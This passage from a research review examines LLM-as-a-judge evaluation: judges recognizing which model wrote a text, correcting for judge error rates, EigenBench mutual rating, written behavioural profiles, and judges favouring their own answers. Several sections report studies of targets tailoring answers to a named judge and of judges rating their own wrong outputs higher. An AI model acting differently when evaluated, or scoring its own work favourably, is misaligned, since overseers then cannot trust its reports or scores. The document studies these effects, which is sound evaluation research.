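The top three assessors tell Claude, GPT and Gemini apart almost perfectly, while the models of mid-2025 showed no sign of being able to. A bias toward famous names can't produce this result, because all three names are famous. The results in the other columns are closer to those of Bai and colleagues, who asked for the exact model and took half of the ten models that wrote the texts from less prominent labs. The best assessors of late 2026 are still poor at naming the exact model and at recognizing models from less prominent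 labs.

When an assessor names one of the big three labs, its answer is also less reliable than the first column suggests. About 38% of the texts came from those labs. If Fable 5.2 had named one of the three every time it was wrong about the remaining texts, its answers naming those labs would have been right only about half the time. It sometimes named other labs instead, so the true figure is higher, but an evaluator who gets the answer "Claude" should still consider that a less familiar model may have written the text.

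Desai and colleagues distinguish two reasons for such mistakes. Often the assessor seems not to recognize the author and defaults to a well-known lab. Its explanation then mentions few of the traits it usually associates with that lab. In other cases, the text does resemble the named lab's. The three best assessors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, and all of them noted a dry wit that they also find in Claude's texts but much less often in those of earlier Kimi and GLM models. By contrast, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of the texts by an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, to its developer, Moonshot. The mistakes are consistent with Anthropic's accusation that the developers of both Kimi and GLM trained on Claude's outputs.

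Assessors rarely name recent models, probably because their training data included few or no texts by those models. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts by three models from before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for one of 1,792 texts by the 2026 models. When assessors are wrong, they usually name an older model from the same lab.

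Fable 5.2 was also better at identifying human writers whose names were more familiar to it. It tried to name who wrote anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, and separately rated its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It identified the writers of 76% of the reviews by people it had rated 3 and none of those by people it had rated 0. A developer could ask a judge to rate its familiarity with other models to predict which ones it is likely to recognize, though the study tested these ratings only on people.

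### Naming a model and knowing how it behaves

Many of the clues that identify which model wrote a text don't help predict how that model behaves. In the study by Desai and colleagues, the assessors said in their explanations that Claude puts spaces around its dashes and GPT leaves out the comma before the last item in a list. Neither habit helps an evaluator estimate how often a model gives up a correct answer under pressure.

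Other clues are closer to dispositions. The researchers pooled assessors' explanations from many correctly attributed texts and found that assessors associate GPT with pointing out gaps in the evidence, Claude with treating opposing views charitably, and Gemini with inventing named sources and quotations in news articles. These descriptions are hypotheses about writing in three genres until someone tests them, for example by counting how often each model invents a quotation. Sun and colleagues also had a model describe how chatbots differ, but it described ChatGPT as detailed and Claude as concise, which is mostly a difference in style.

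Recognizing the lab can even mislead an assessor about a model's behavior, because the assessor tends to mistake a new model for an older one. Two releases of the same model can also behave quite differently, as the releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Even knowing the correct name may do little to improve predictions, as Blandfort and Pawar found when they tested forecasts for named models.

A model's name is more useful for judging its capability. Choi and colleagues had models write explanations of math problems for a second model, the solver. When the explaining models were given the solver's name, the accuracy of weaker solvers such as Mistral 7B rose by up to 10%, apparently because their explanations were more structured. Strong solvers gained almost nothing. This fits Lorenz and Fritz's success in forecasting the scores of named agents.

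An assessor can also know how a model behaves without knowing its name. The judge in the AgentHabit study produced distinctive profiles without being told which model it was reading. Accurate scoring depends on the transcript's content, and recognizing the model can at best supplement it.

### Hiding names from judges

Evaluators often remove model names from a judge's prompt to keep a model's reputation from affecting its score. This is worth doing because even a false label can influence a judge. But the evaluation isn't blind if the judge can infer which model wrote the text, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often could in Dietrich's study. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could probably do the same in most comparisons among Claude, GPT and Gemini. Recognition may also lead to self-preference, since St. Amand and colleagues found that training models to recognize their own texts could make them rank those texts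 higher.

Rewriting the answers before the judge sees them hides more of the clues to which model wrote them. Desai and colleagues tested this on people's writing by having Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of peer reviews that had never been public under their authors' names. Opus 5.5 and Argon identified the author of about 41% of the originals and about 15% of the rewritten versions. It is less certain how well rewriting works on models' texts. Trained classifiers still identified most authors after a paraphrase, but they had learned from labeled paraphrases, which a judge normally doesn't have.

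However, rewriting changes what the judge is supposed to assess. A careful paraphrase may do little harm when the judge is checking whether an answer is factually correct, but it can remove the evidence of how verbose, cautious or flattering a model is. The score will then partly reflect the model that did the rewriting.

An easier precaution is to ask the judge, after the scoring, to name the author of each text, and to compare its accuracy with chance and with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If the judge does no better, recognition is less likely to have affected the scores. The check isn't conclusive, because a judge that scores many texts with known authors could learn to recognize them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 99.6% with a few dozen examples.

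The judge's name should also stay hidden from the target. Choi and colleagues had models answer each question twice, once after being told which model would judge the answer and once without being told. The judge then compared the two answers. The researchers conclude that models can tailor their answers to a named judge's presumed preferences. The judge may prefer the tailored answer just because the target put more effort into it, so that preference doesn't show that the target understood that judge in particular. Either way, the judge would be scoring behavior that the target might not show to an ordinary user.

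## Scoring another model's traits from its transcripts

A judge can score a target's traits without knowing which model it is reading. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The evaluator writes a definition of the trait, such as "agrees with the user even when the user is wrong".
2. The evaluator chooses a scale, which may be a yes-or-no label, a score from 1 to 5 or a choice between two answers.
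3. The judge reads a transcript and gives its verdict.
4. The evaluator averages the verdicts over many transcripts to get the target's score.

A trait score describes how the target comes across to the judge. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) treats its judges' Big Five ratings as estimates of perceived personality. The difference between perceived and actual traits matters less when the trait is defined by something an evaluator can count. An evaluator can compare a sycophancy score with how often the target abandons correct answers, but there is no such count for warmth.

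### Errors that averaging leaves in

Some definitions are much easier to apply than others. Contreras compared people's and judges' ratings of the same 300 text samples. The correlation was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference, the closest of his five traits to sycophancy. Averaging the samples from each of the 25 models raised the correlation for guardedness to 0.78, but deference still had the lowest correlation. Averaging cancels out random errors in the ratings, but it can't help if judges and people look for different things.

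The rating scale affects how good the agreement looks. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a judge's Big Five scores matched a human annotator's exactly in 62% of cases and came within one point in 88%. The 88% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two raters picking at random from the middle three points of a five-point scale would be within one point of each other 78% of the time.

Traits are also easier to score when the transcripts vary widely in how strongly they show them. *PERSONA* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.91 between its judge and three experts, but it deliberately strengthened and weakened traits by changing the model's internal activity. Such large differences are easier to rank than those between ordinary assistants.

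Judges can also be consistently harsh or lenient. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of translation and grammar, three judges gave scores that averaged 0.21 points lower than people's. If the judges are equally harsh on every model, the scores are lower but the models rank the same.

With yes-or-no labels, the effect of a judge's errors can be calculated. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for the share of transcripts p that a judge will flag:

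p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Here θ is the true share of transcripts that show the behavior, q₁ is the judge's sensitivity (the share of those transcripts that it flags), and q₀ is its specificity (the share of the other transcripts that it leaves unflagged). Suppose a target model tells lies in 2% of its transcripts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The judge will flag 6.5% of the transcripts, and about three quarters of those flags will be false alarms. Scoring more transcripts doesn't correct this error, because the flagged share converges to 6.5% rather than 2%.

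*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends solving the formula for the true rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, this gives 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%. The evaluator has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from transcripts that people have labeled, and when the behavior is rare, small errors in those estimates can change the corrected rate a lot. If the estimated specificity is 97% instead of 95%, the corrected rate is 4.5%, and if it is 93%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero, which is impossible.

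*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Evaluators can reuse the same human labels for several targets only if the judge makes errors at the same rates for all of them, which isn't true of a judge that favors its own outputs or those of its model family.

### The wording of the judge's instructions

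Even with the definition fixed, the rest of the judge's prompt can change the score. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' answers to the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether each answer was harmful, using twelve different prompts.

All twelve prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behavior. Six had the judge assess the answer claim by claim, and six had it assess the answer as a whole. Three prompts in each group also described the judge as an experienced safety expert. Zhang worded each of the four combinations in three ways that were intended to mean the same thing.

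| Target | Lowest rate of harmful answers | Highest rate | Largest change from rewording alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 |

Changing only the prompt moved DeepSeek V3's measured rate by 24.2 percentage points. Asking for a claim-by-claim assessment or adding the expert persona changed it by only 2 to 3 points on average. Most of the movement came from the wording, since rewording one combination of these options could move the rate by 20.1 points.

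Copyright requests explain much of the instability. They make up a quarter of the benchmark, and the rate of harmful answers to them varied by 39.6 points, enough to move the overall rate by about 10 points. The other six categories together could move it by less than 3 points. The judge's inconsistency was therefore mostly about copyright, such as whether a paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful. The rate for chemical and biological requests varied by only 4.3 points, but that is large compared with their average rate of 5.5%.

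Clear differences between targets remained when the prompt wording changed. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all twelve prompts. But when Zhang repeatedly resampled the requests, which of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the higher rate depended on the prompt in 83.6% of the samples.

Zhang also measured agreement between prompts with Cohen's kappa, which averaged 0.62 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only judge. In a second analysis with three judge models, it fell to 0.47. It is unclear how much of the drop came from the judge models, because each used different prompts. GLM-5, for example, received only the third version of each combination. It flagged 14.2% of answers, compared with 7.9% for Claude and 8.6% for MiniMax M2, but the third version had also led to more flags when Claude was the only judge.

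The study had no human labels, so it can't show which prompt was most accurate. An evaluator who reports a single rate should at least publish the judge's full prompt, and preferably also the range of rates under several wordings.

### Ratings from several observers

Evaluators can also average the ratings of several judges, as psychologists do when they ask a person's friends or colleagues to describe them. *Beyond Self-Reports* (Huang and Hadfi, 2025) tested this with 100 characters played by GPT-4o. The prompts used adjectives such as "timid" and "silent" to set the strength of each character's Big Five traits on a scale from 1 to 6.

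GPT-4o also played fifteen observers, who were the character's friends, relatives or coworkers. Each held five conversations with the character and then rated it from 1 to 5 on 50 statements such as "being the life of the party". The researchers averaged the observers' ratings and had the character fill out the same questionnaire about itself. For a small sample, human annotators also rated the characters from the dialogues. The table shows Spearman correlations.

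| Trait | Self-ratings and assigned traits | Observers' ratings and assigned traits | Self-ratings and human ratings | Observers' ratings and human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.97 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Extraversion | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Neuroticism | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The observers' rankings of the characters were closer to the human annotators' than self-ratings were on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism. Self-ratings were slightly closer on extraversion, and Huang and Hadfi report a similarly small lead on conscientiousness. Extraversion is easy to see in conversation, so a character that follows its instructions will show it clearly.

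The self-ratings mostly repeated the prompt. The characters still had the adjectives in their context when they answered the questionnaire, while the observers had only the conversations. This doesn't establish that the observers are accurate. Correlations of 0.42 and 0.48 with human ratings are modest, and the assigned personalities differed from one another much more than ordinary assistants are likely to by default.

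Observers also rated the characters 0.91 points more agreeable and 0.39 points more conscientious, on average, than the characters rated themselves. Huang and Hadfi suspect that training has biased the self-ratings. But GPT-4o may instead play disagreeable characters too politely, or rate them too leniently. The rank correlations with human ratings can't distinguish between these explanations because they depend only on the order of the ratings.

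The benefit of adding observers leveled off at five to seven. Each observer also added five new conversations, so the improvement may have come from the extra conversations rather than the extra observers. And because every observer was GPT-4o, averaging doesn't remove the mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently.

### EigenBench

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, use different models as judges and have them assess one another. They designed the method for traits such as kindness, on which reasonable judges may disagree. It works as follows:

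1. The researchers choose a group of models, a set of scenarios and a "constitution", a written list of criteria for the trait. The scenarios are mostly questions from the online forum AskReddit.
2. Two models answer the same scenario without knowing the criteria.
3. A judge from the same group reads both answers without the authors' names, comments on each, and picks the one that better fits the criteria or declares a tie.
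4. The judge repeats the comparison with the answers in reverse order. If it now prefers the other answer, the result counts as a tie.
5. A statistical model uses all the comparisons to estimate a disposition for each target and a lens for each judge.
6. These estimates produce a matrix of how much each judge trusts each target, and the matrix determines both the final scores and the weight of each judge's opinion.

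In Chang and colleagues' example, the scenario is a question about how humans will become extinct. DeepSeek V3 jokes that they will trip over their own shoelaces on the way to the apocalypse. Claude Sonnet 4 prefers Grok 4's milder answer because it shows more compassion.

The reverse comparison is necessary because some judges favor whichever answer appears first, or whichever appears second. GPT-4.1 nano chose the first answer in both orders for 42% of pairs when it had not commented on the answers beforehand, and for 24% when it had. Claude 3 Haiku chose the second answer in both orders for 40% of pairs without commenting beforehand, and for 26% after commenting.

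In step 5, each disposition and each lens is a short list of numbers. The disposition vⱼ describes how strongly target j shows several aspects of the trait, and the lens uᵢ describes how much judge i cares about each aspect. Together they give the strength of target j in the eyes of judge i:

sᵢⱼ = exp(uᵢ · vⱼ)

If we ignore ties, the judge prefers target j to target k with probability sᵢⱼ / (sᵢⱼ + sᵢₖ). The trust Tᵢⱼ is the probability that judge i would pick target j as the best of the whole group, which is sᵢⱼ divided by the sum of all the strengths that this judge assigns. The final scores t solve the equation

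tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢTᵢⱼ

Each target's score is the average of the judges' trust in it, weighted by the judges' own scores. If judge A assigns strengths of 6, 3 and 1 to models A, B and C, its trust in them is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as in the first row below.

| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With equal weights, A, B and C score 0.433, 0.300 and 0.267, the averages of their columns. These scores become the weights for the next round, which raises A's score to 0.433 × 0.6 + 0.300 × 0.5 + 0.267 × 0.2 = 0.463. After more rounds, the scores settle at about 0.489, 0.311 and 0.200. On the Elo scale that Chang and colleagues use, where 1500 corresponds to an equal share, these scores equal 1567, 1488 and 1411. Judge C's weight fell from a third to a fifth because the other two judges gave its answers low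 scores.

The calculation would be the same if C were the kindest model and the other two mistook flattery for kindness. The method assumes that models that fit the criteria better are also better at judging which models fit them. Chang and colleagues find this plausible for kindness, but note that plainspoken models may not be better judges of plain speaking.

EigenBench can detect a large deliberate change. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1426 on a constitution about being loving, the lowest of six models. It scored 1573 after training on that constitution and 1579 with the constitution in its prompt.

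The researchers gave each of five models five persona prompts, such as an empathetic and a corporate one, to see how much of a score depends on the underlying model. They attribute 79% of the variation in kindness scores to the persona and 21% to the model. The 21% comes from differences between the models' averages, and the 79% is all the remaining variation, so it also includes random error and any cases where a persona affected one model more than another. The split also depends on the chosen personas, and milder ones would probably have increased the model's share.

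The scores also depend on the scenarios. Among five models, Grok 4 ranked fourth for kindness on the AskReddit questions, with 1468, but second on questions people had asked a chatbot, with 1559. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 1530 to 1460. Chang and colleagues call the scores relatively consistent, but the order of these two models reversed. Rewriting the constitution mattered less. When each of the five models wrote its own version of a constitution on conservatism, the scores varied by a standard deviation of at most 16 points, and models had no advantage under the versions they wrote.

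### Whether consensus can stand in for truth

Chang and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. Fifteen models answered GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, and judged one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. The resulting ranking was close to the models' ranking by accuracy, with a Kendall's tau of 0.77. (Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.) The method still made some large errors. It ranked Kimi K2 eighth, though it was third in accuracy, and ranked a Qwen model first that was fourth in accuracy.

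The GPQA test is evidence that mutual judgment can recover a hidden ranking, but science questions are a favorable case. Correct answers to a question all match, while wrong answers may be split among three options, so agreement suggests that an answer is right. For a trait such as kindness, models' ratings may agree because they all favor warm phrasing. The test also doesn't show that weighting the judges helps, since a simple average might have recovered the order just as well.

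For kindness, the researchers compared the models' judgments with those of seven people, some of whom wrote the paper. They calculated each judge's scores for eight targets and measured the distance between two judges as the sum of the absolute differences between their scores. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model, so the researchers conclude that models agree with people about as closely as people agree with one another.

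The average for people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Excluding these zeros raises the average to about 0.37, which makes the models look even better. But each person made only about 400 comparisons, and random error in these small samples increases the distance between two people more than the distance between a person and a model. A distance of 0.31 is also large, since the published consensus scores are only about 0.19 away from giving all eight models the same score.

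Research with verified labels shows more directly how judges can agree and be wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers on RewardBench, where the correct choice is known. Their main panel consisted of five small open models, each with two prompt styles. The average correlation ρ between the errors of two judges was 0.206. They convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

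n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten judges, the result is about 3.5. This figure describes how much evidence the votes contain and doesn't predict the majority's accuracy. An evaluator who treats the ten votes as independent will be overconfident. A test that treated them as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples of 100 pairs from one part of RewardBench, while a test that counted each pair only once found one in 52%.

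More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The errors of frontier models from different providers were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models, so choosing judges from different developers doesn't solve the problem. The errors of frontier models and small open models correlated at only 0.07. Combining six frontier judges with five small ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the GPT, Claude and Grok models, at 91.5% compared with 93.3%.

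Safety comparisons were harder. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers compared for safety, the same three frontier judges averaged 71% accuracy, and their majority vote reached only 68%. Voting did not correct the errors the judges shared.

Other studies also found that judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of automated judge agreed with each other more than with the labels. It lists several possible causes, including shared training data, overly literal reading and a reluctance to give top scores, but its data could not show which were responsible.

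Model judges can agree with one another more than they agree with people. The three judges in *M-GATE* had an average correlation of 0.83 with one another but only about 0.65 with individual human raters. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that judges of legal reasoning agreed with one another far more than the human annotators did, and concluded that the judges followed a shared model pattern rather than human judgment. All three judges ranked the tested setups in the same order, so a ranking can be robust across judges even when their scores differ.

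An evaluator therefore still needs to check the scores when a panel of judges is unanimous, including in automated audits. In EigenBench, a shared error can gain influence because judges that make the same mistake give one another more weight. For countable behaviors, the best check is to compare the scores with measured rates. For traits that depend partly on the reader's interpretation, people's ratings are the most relevant standard, although people disagree too.

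### Written profiles

A score gives the strength of a trait but not the situations in which it appears, so some researchers have a model write a description instead. In *Report Cards*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a target model's answers in small batches and update a summary of the target's strengths and weaknesses after each batch. They then tested whether each summary was specific to its target and faithful to the target's abilities.

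To test specificity, the researchers gave another model two summaries and two sets of answers to the same quiz, and asked which summary belonged to which set. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The results below are for four of the ten topics, with nine targets and three-question quizzes.

| Topic | With summaries | With sample answers instead | Assuming the stronger target did better |
|---|---|---|---|
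| High school mathematics | 75% | 71% | 72% |
| High school biology | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Accepting a change to worse goals | 74% | 90% | 56% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 80% | 95% | 60% |

On the exam topics, the summaries were at most 3 percentage points better than assuming that the generally stronger target had done better on the quiz, so they contained little information about a target beyond how capable it was. On the two topics at the bottom, which are closer to dispositions, the summaries were about 20 points better than this assumption, so they did contain information beyond general capability.

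A few sample answers worked even better on those two topics, but this was partly because the targets used recognizable phrases. When the researchers removed the targets' reasoning and kept only their final choices, the summaries gave the best results.

To test whether the summaries were faithful, Yang and colleagues had a judge compare pairs of them and pick the better target model. They turned these choices into a ranking score for each model and compared it with a score based on the model's actual answers. The summaries predicted the actual results better than a general chatbot ranking or a few sample answers. But this test covered only exam questions and Chinese grammar, so it doesn't show that a written account of a disposition is faithful.

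Eighteen volunteers gave the summaries average scores above 4 out of 5 for relevance, informativeness and clarity. Models' ratings on the same criteria agreed only weakly to moderately with the volunteers' ratings. The volunteers saw one question, one answer and an excerpt of the summary, so they could notice a contradiction but couldn't tell whether the excerpt described the target's usual behavior. In one summary, Claude 3.5 Sonnet "consistently demonstrates unwavering commitment to its ethical principles". A reader trying to predict whether the model will accept correction would learn more from knowing what share of proposed changes it refused, and which ones.

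In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 prompts to 18 models and had a judge, Claude Opus 4.1, score every answer against a written rubric. The same judge then wrote a report on each model's character, using the scores, a personality type and a selection of its own earlier explanations. A scoring error can therefore reappear in the report as part of a convincing description.

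The evidence behind each trait is thin. The sycophancy score comes from two prompts, one based on the premise that the Earth is flat and the other on the premise that the Eiffel Tower was built as a military watchtower. Among the large models, scores ranged from 0.25 for Grok 4 to a perfect 1.00 for two models, one of which was the judge. Two prompts are too few to establish how often a model gives in, let alone why, so Pei and colleagues' conclusion that sycophancy depends on how developers choose to train their models may be true but remains unproven. Neither prompt tests whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, which matters because Huang and Zhang's results show that sycophancy depends heavily on how a user disagrees.

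The personality types have a similar problem. Sixteen of the 18 models received one of two closely related Myers-Briggs types, ISTJ or ESTJ, which the paper interprets as a default persona produced by training. But the prompts make this result likely. One asks for a summary of key events in the Apollo 11 mission, and a chronological list of facts counts as evidence for S (sensing). Another asks for a three-day travel plan, and a day-by-day itinerary counts as evidence for J (judging). A model that just does what the user asked will tend to receive both letters.

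## Judges that favor their own output

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. In the study by Pei and colleagues, the judge, Claude Opus 4.1, gave itself a perfect score on sycophancy. That score may be accurate, or it may reflect self-preference. Researchers have to know what score the outputs deserve before they can call any excess a bias.

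Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions, and exactly one of the two answers is correct each time. If the judge picks its own answer 70 times, that count alone doesn't prove that it is biased or fair. If its own answer was correct in 70 of the cases, a perfect judge would have picked it just as often. But the judge might instead have picked its own answer in 60 of the 70 cases where that answer was correct and in 10 of the 30 where it was wrong, so that its 20 mistakes cancel out in the total.

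The 10 cases in which the judge picked its own wrong answer matter most, but even these may not be due to self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong may not know enough to recognize the right answer, so it would choose badly no matter who wrote the answers. Since 2024, researchers have controlled for these other explanations one at a time, and the measured effect has shrunk a lot.

### The link with self-recognition

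*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles. Each model then saw pairs of summaries, one of its own and one by another model or a person. In one prompt it had to pick the better summary, and in another the one it had written.

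The models favored their own summaries, GPT-4 especially. To check whether GPT-4's summaries were simply better, the researchers had people compare the three models' summaries. People preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, a much smaller lead than GPT-4 gave itself.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles. Both became more than 90% accurate, and across the trained versions, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of texts, fell on the same line.

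Panickssery and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The training may have created the link instead. It rewarded a model for choosing its own summary from a pair, and the preference test used the same kind of pair, so the habit could have carried over to that test. The untrained models' preferences were also inconsistent. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time.

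### Tasks with right answers

A few hundred human votes on summaries are a rough measure of quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead used math problems, exam questions and programming tasks, whose answers could be checked. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, in both orders and without model names. A judge's choice of its own answer counted as legitimate if only that answer was correct, and as harmful if only the other one was.

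Models that solved more tasks picked their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. They were also more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. On math problems where exactly one answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right in 96.6% of the cases where it picked its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still picked that answer 86% of the time.

Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that strong models' preference for their own output is mostly legitimate. This describes the outcome correctly but is little evidence of how well the models judge. The two figures together imply that Qwen2.5-72B had the correct answer in roughly 96% of the pairs that counted, so a judge that always picked its own answer without reading either one would have had about the same share of legitimate choices.

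The 86% is the more informative figure. That rate was higher for stronger models on the math and exam questions, even though they made fewer mistakes. An evaluator who uses a strong model to check its own work will therefore get unreliable verdicts when the work is wrong, which is when the check is needed.

### An independent estimate of quality

Most of what judges score has no answer key. For such tasks, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a panel of three outside models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, to estimate which answer was better. Their measure, the DBG score, is

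DBG = (judge's win rate for its own answers) − (panel's win rate for the same answers)

A positive DBG score means that the judge rates its own answers higher than the panel does. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B, while the panel gave them 54.5%. Qwen's score was therefore −2.2 points, so by this measure it had underrated itself. Llama as the judge gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, so comparing only the two models' judgments would have suggested that Qwen was slightly biased toward itself.

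The panel is a reasonable but imperfect standard. People agreed with it on 74 of 100 sample comparisons between two Llama models, and the larger model's overall win rate was similar under both sets of judgments (63% and 66%).

DBG scores were much higher for small models. Against the same Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. This is compatible with the finding that stronger models stand by their mistakes more often, because the DBG score covers all answers and weak models have many more bad answers to misjudge. The score also counts guessing as self-preference. A model that picks at random will give itself a win rate of 50%, so if the panel gives it 8%, its DBG score will be 42 points even though it doesn't favor its own answers.

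### Swapping in another model's mistake

In January 2026, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for judges that guess or simply don't know the answer. It works as follows:

1. The researchers find the questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a reference answer.
2. They record how likely the judge is to pick its own answer over the reference.
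3. They replace the judge's answer with one from another model that was also wrong, or also worse than the reference.
4. They record how likely the judge is to pick the replacement over the same reference.
5. They subtract the second probability from the first.

In the example at the start of this section, the judge picked its own wrong answer in 10 of 30 cases. If it also picks another model's wrong answer in 9 of the 30, only one of those 10 choices might be due to authorship.

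The researchers applied this control to the set-ups of four earlier papers, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows a selection.

| Judge and task | Picks its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer (points) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
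| Qwen2.5-0.5B, open-ended instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 32.9% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, exam questions | 53.9% | +2.8 | 173 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, exam questions | 60.0% | +12.9 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, exam questions | 62.0% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, exam questions | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |

The first row supports the suspicion that the smallest models were guessing. Qwen2.5-0.5B picked the worse answer half the time, whether or not it had written that answer.

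The average of 10.4% hides a clear pattern by model size. On exam questions, the excess rose steadily across the five Qwen2.5 models, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest, which kept nearly a third of its original self-preference. Llama-3.3-70B kept more than a third. The figures for these two models come from only 50 to 60 questions each, since strong models make few mistakes, but both are statistically significant. The claim that 90% of self-preference is an artifact is therefore wrong for large judges.

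The effect reversed on the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to pick their own worse summary than to pick another model's worse summary. This result is less certain than the results for exam questions, because "worse" only means that GPT-5 ranked both summaries below the same reference, so the other model's summary may still have been better than the judge's own. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge this problem for subjective tasks.

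A judge might also prefer its own wrong answer to another model's different wrong answer because it still judges its own to be correct. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer. The results were noisier but consistent with the main ones, so agreement with the answer can't fully explain the remaining self-preference.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead looked for pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 20 models' answers to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average ratings differed by at most 0.25 points. The researchers measured how often each judge picked its own answer from such pairs and compared this with a baseline from pairs without its answers. They also found that more capable judges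 often didn't show less self-preference, and sometimes showed more.

But the paired answers may be less equal than they look. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when rating the same answer, more than twice the threshold. If both systematically underrate one model's answers, that model will seem biased as a judge even when it is right to prefer its own.

### Familiar text, recognizable words and shared opinions

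Three explanations have been proposed for any self-preference that remains. The simplest is familiarity: a model's writing consists largely of words to which it assigns high probability. If judges favor predictable text, they will tend to favor their own, but they would also favor equally predictable text by anyone else. The second is that the judge recognizes its own style, and the third is that it agrees with what the text says.

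*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested the second and third. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, and explained their choices. Each model then compared its own wrong answers with another model's correct ones. In these comparisons, claiming to have written an answer correlated at 0.63 with preferring it.

The researchers then had another model replace two words of the judge's explanation with synonyms. After this change, the judges recognized their own answers less often and picked the correct answer more often. The synonyms probably didn't cause this by making the explanations worse. People who compared 500 original and altered explanations found them equal in quality, and the same alterations changed a judge's choices much less when neither answer was its own.

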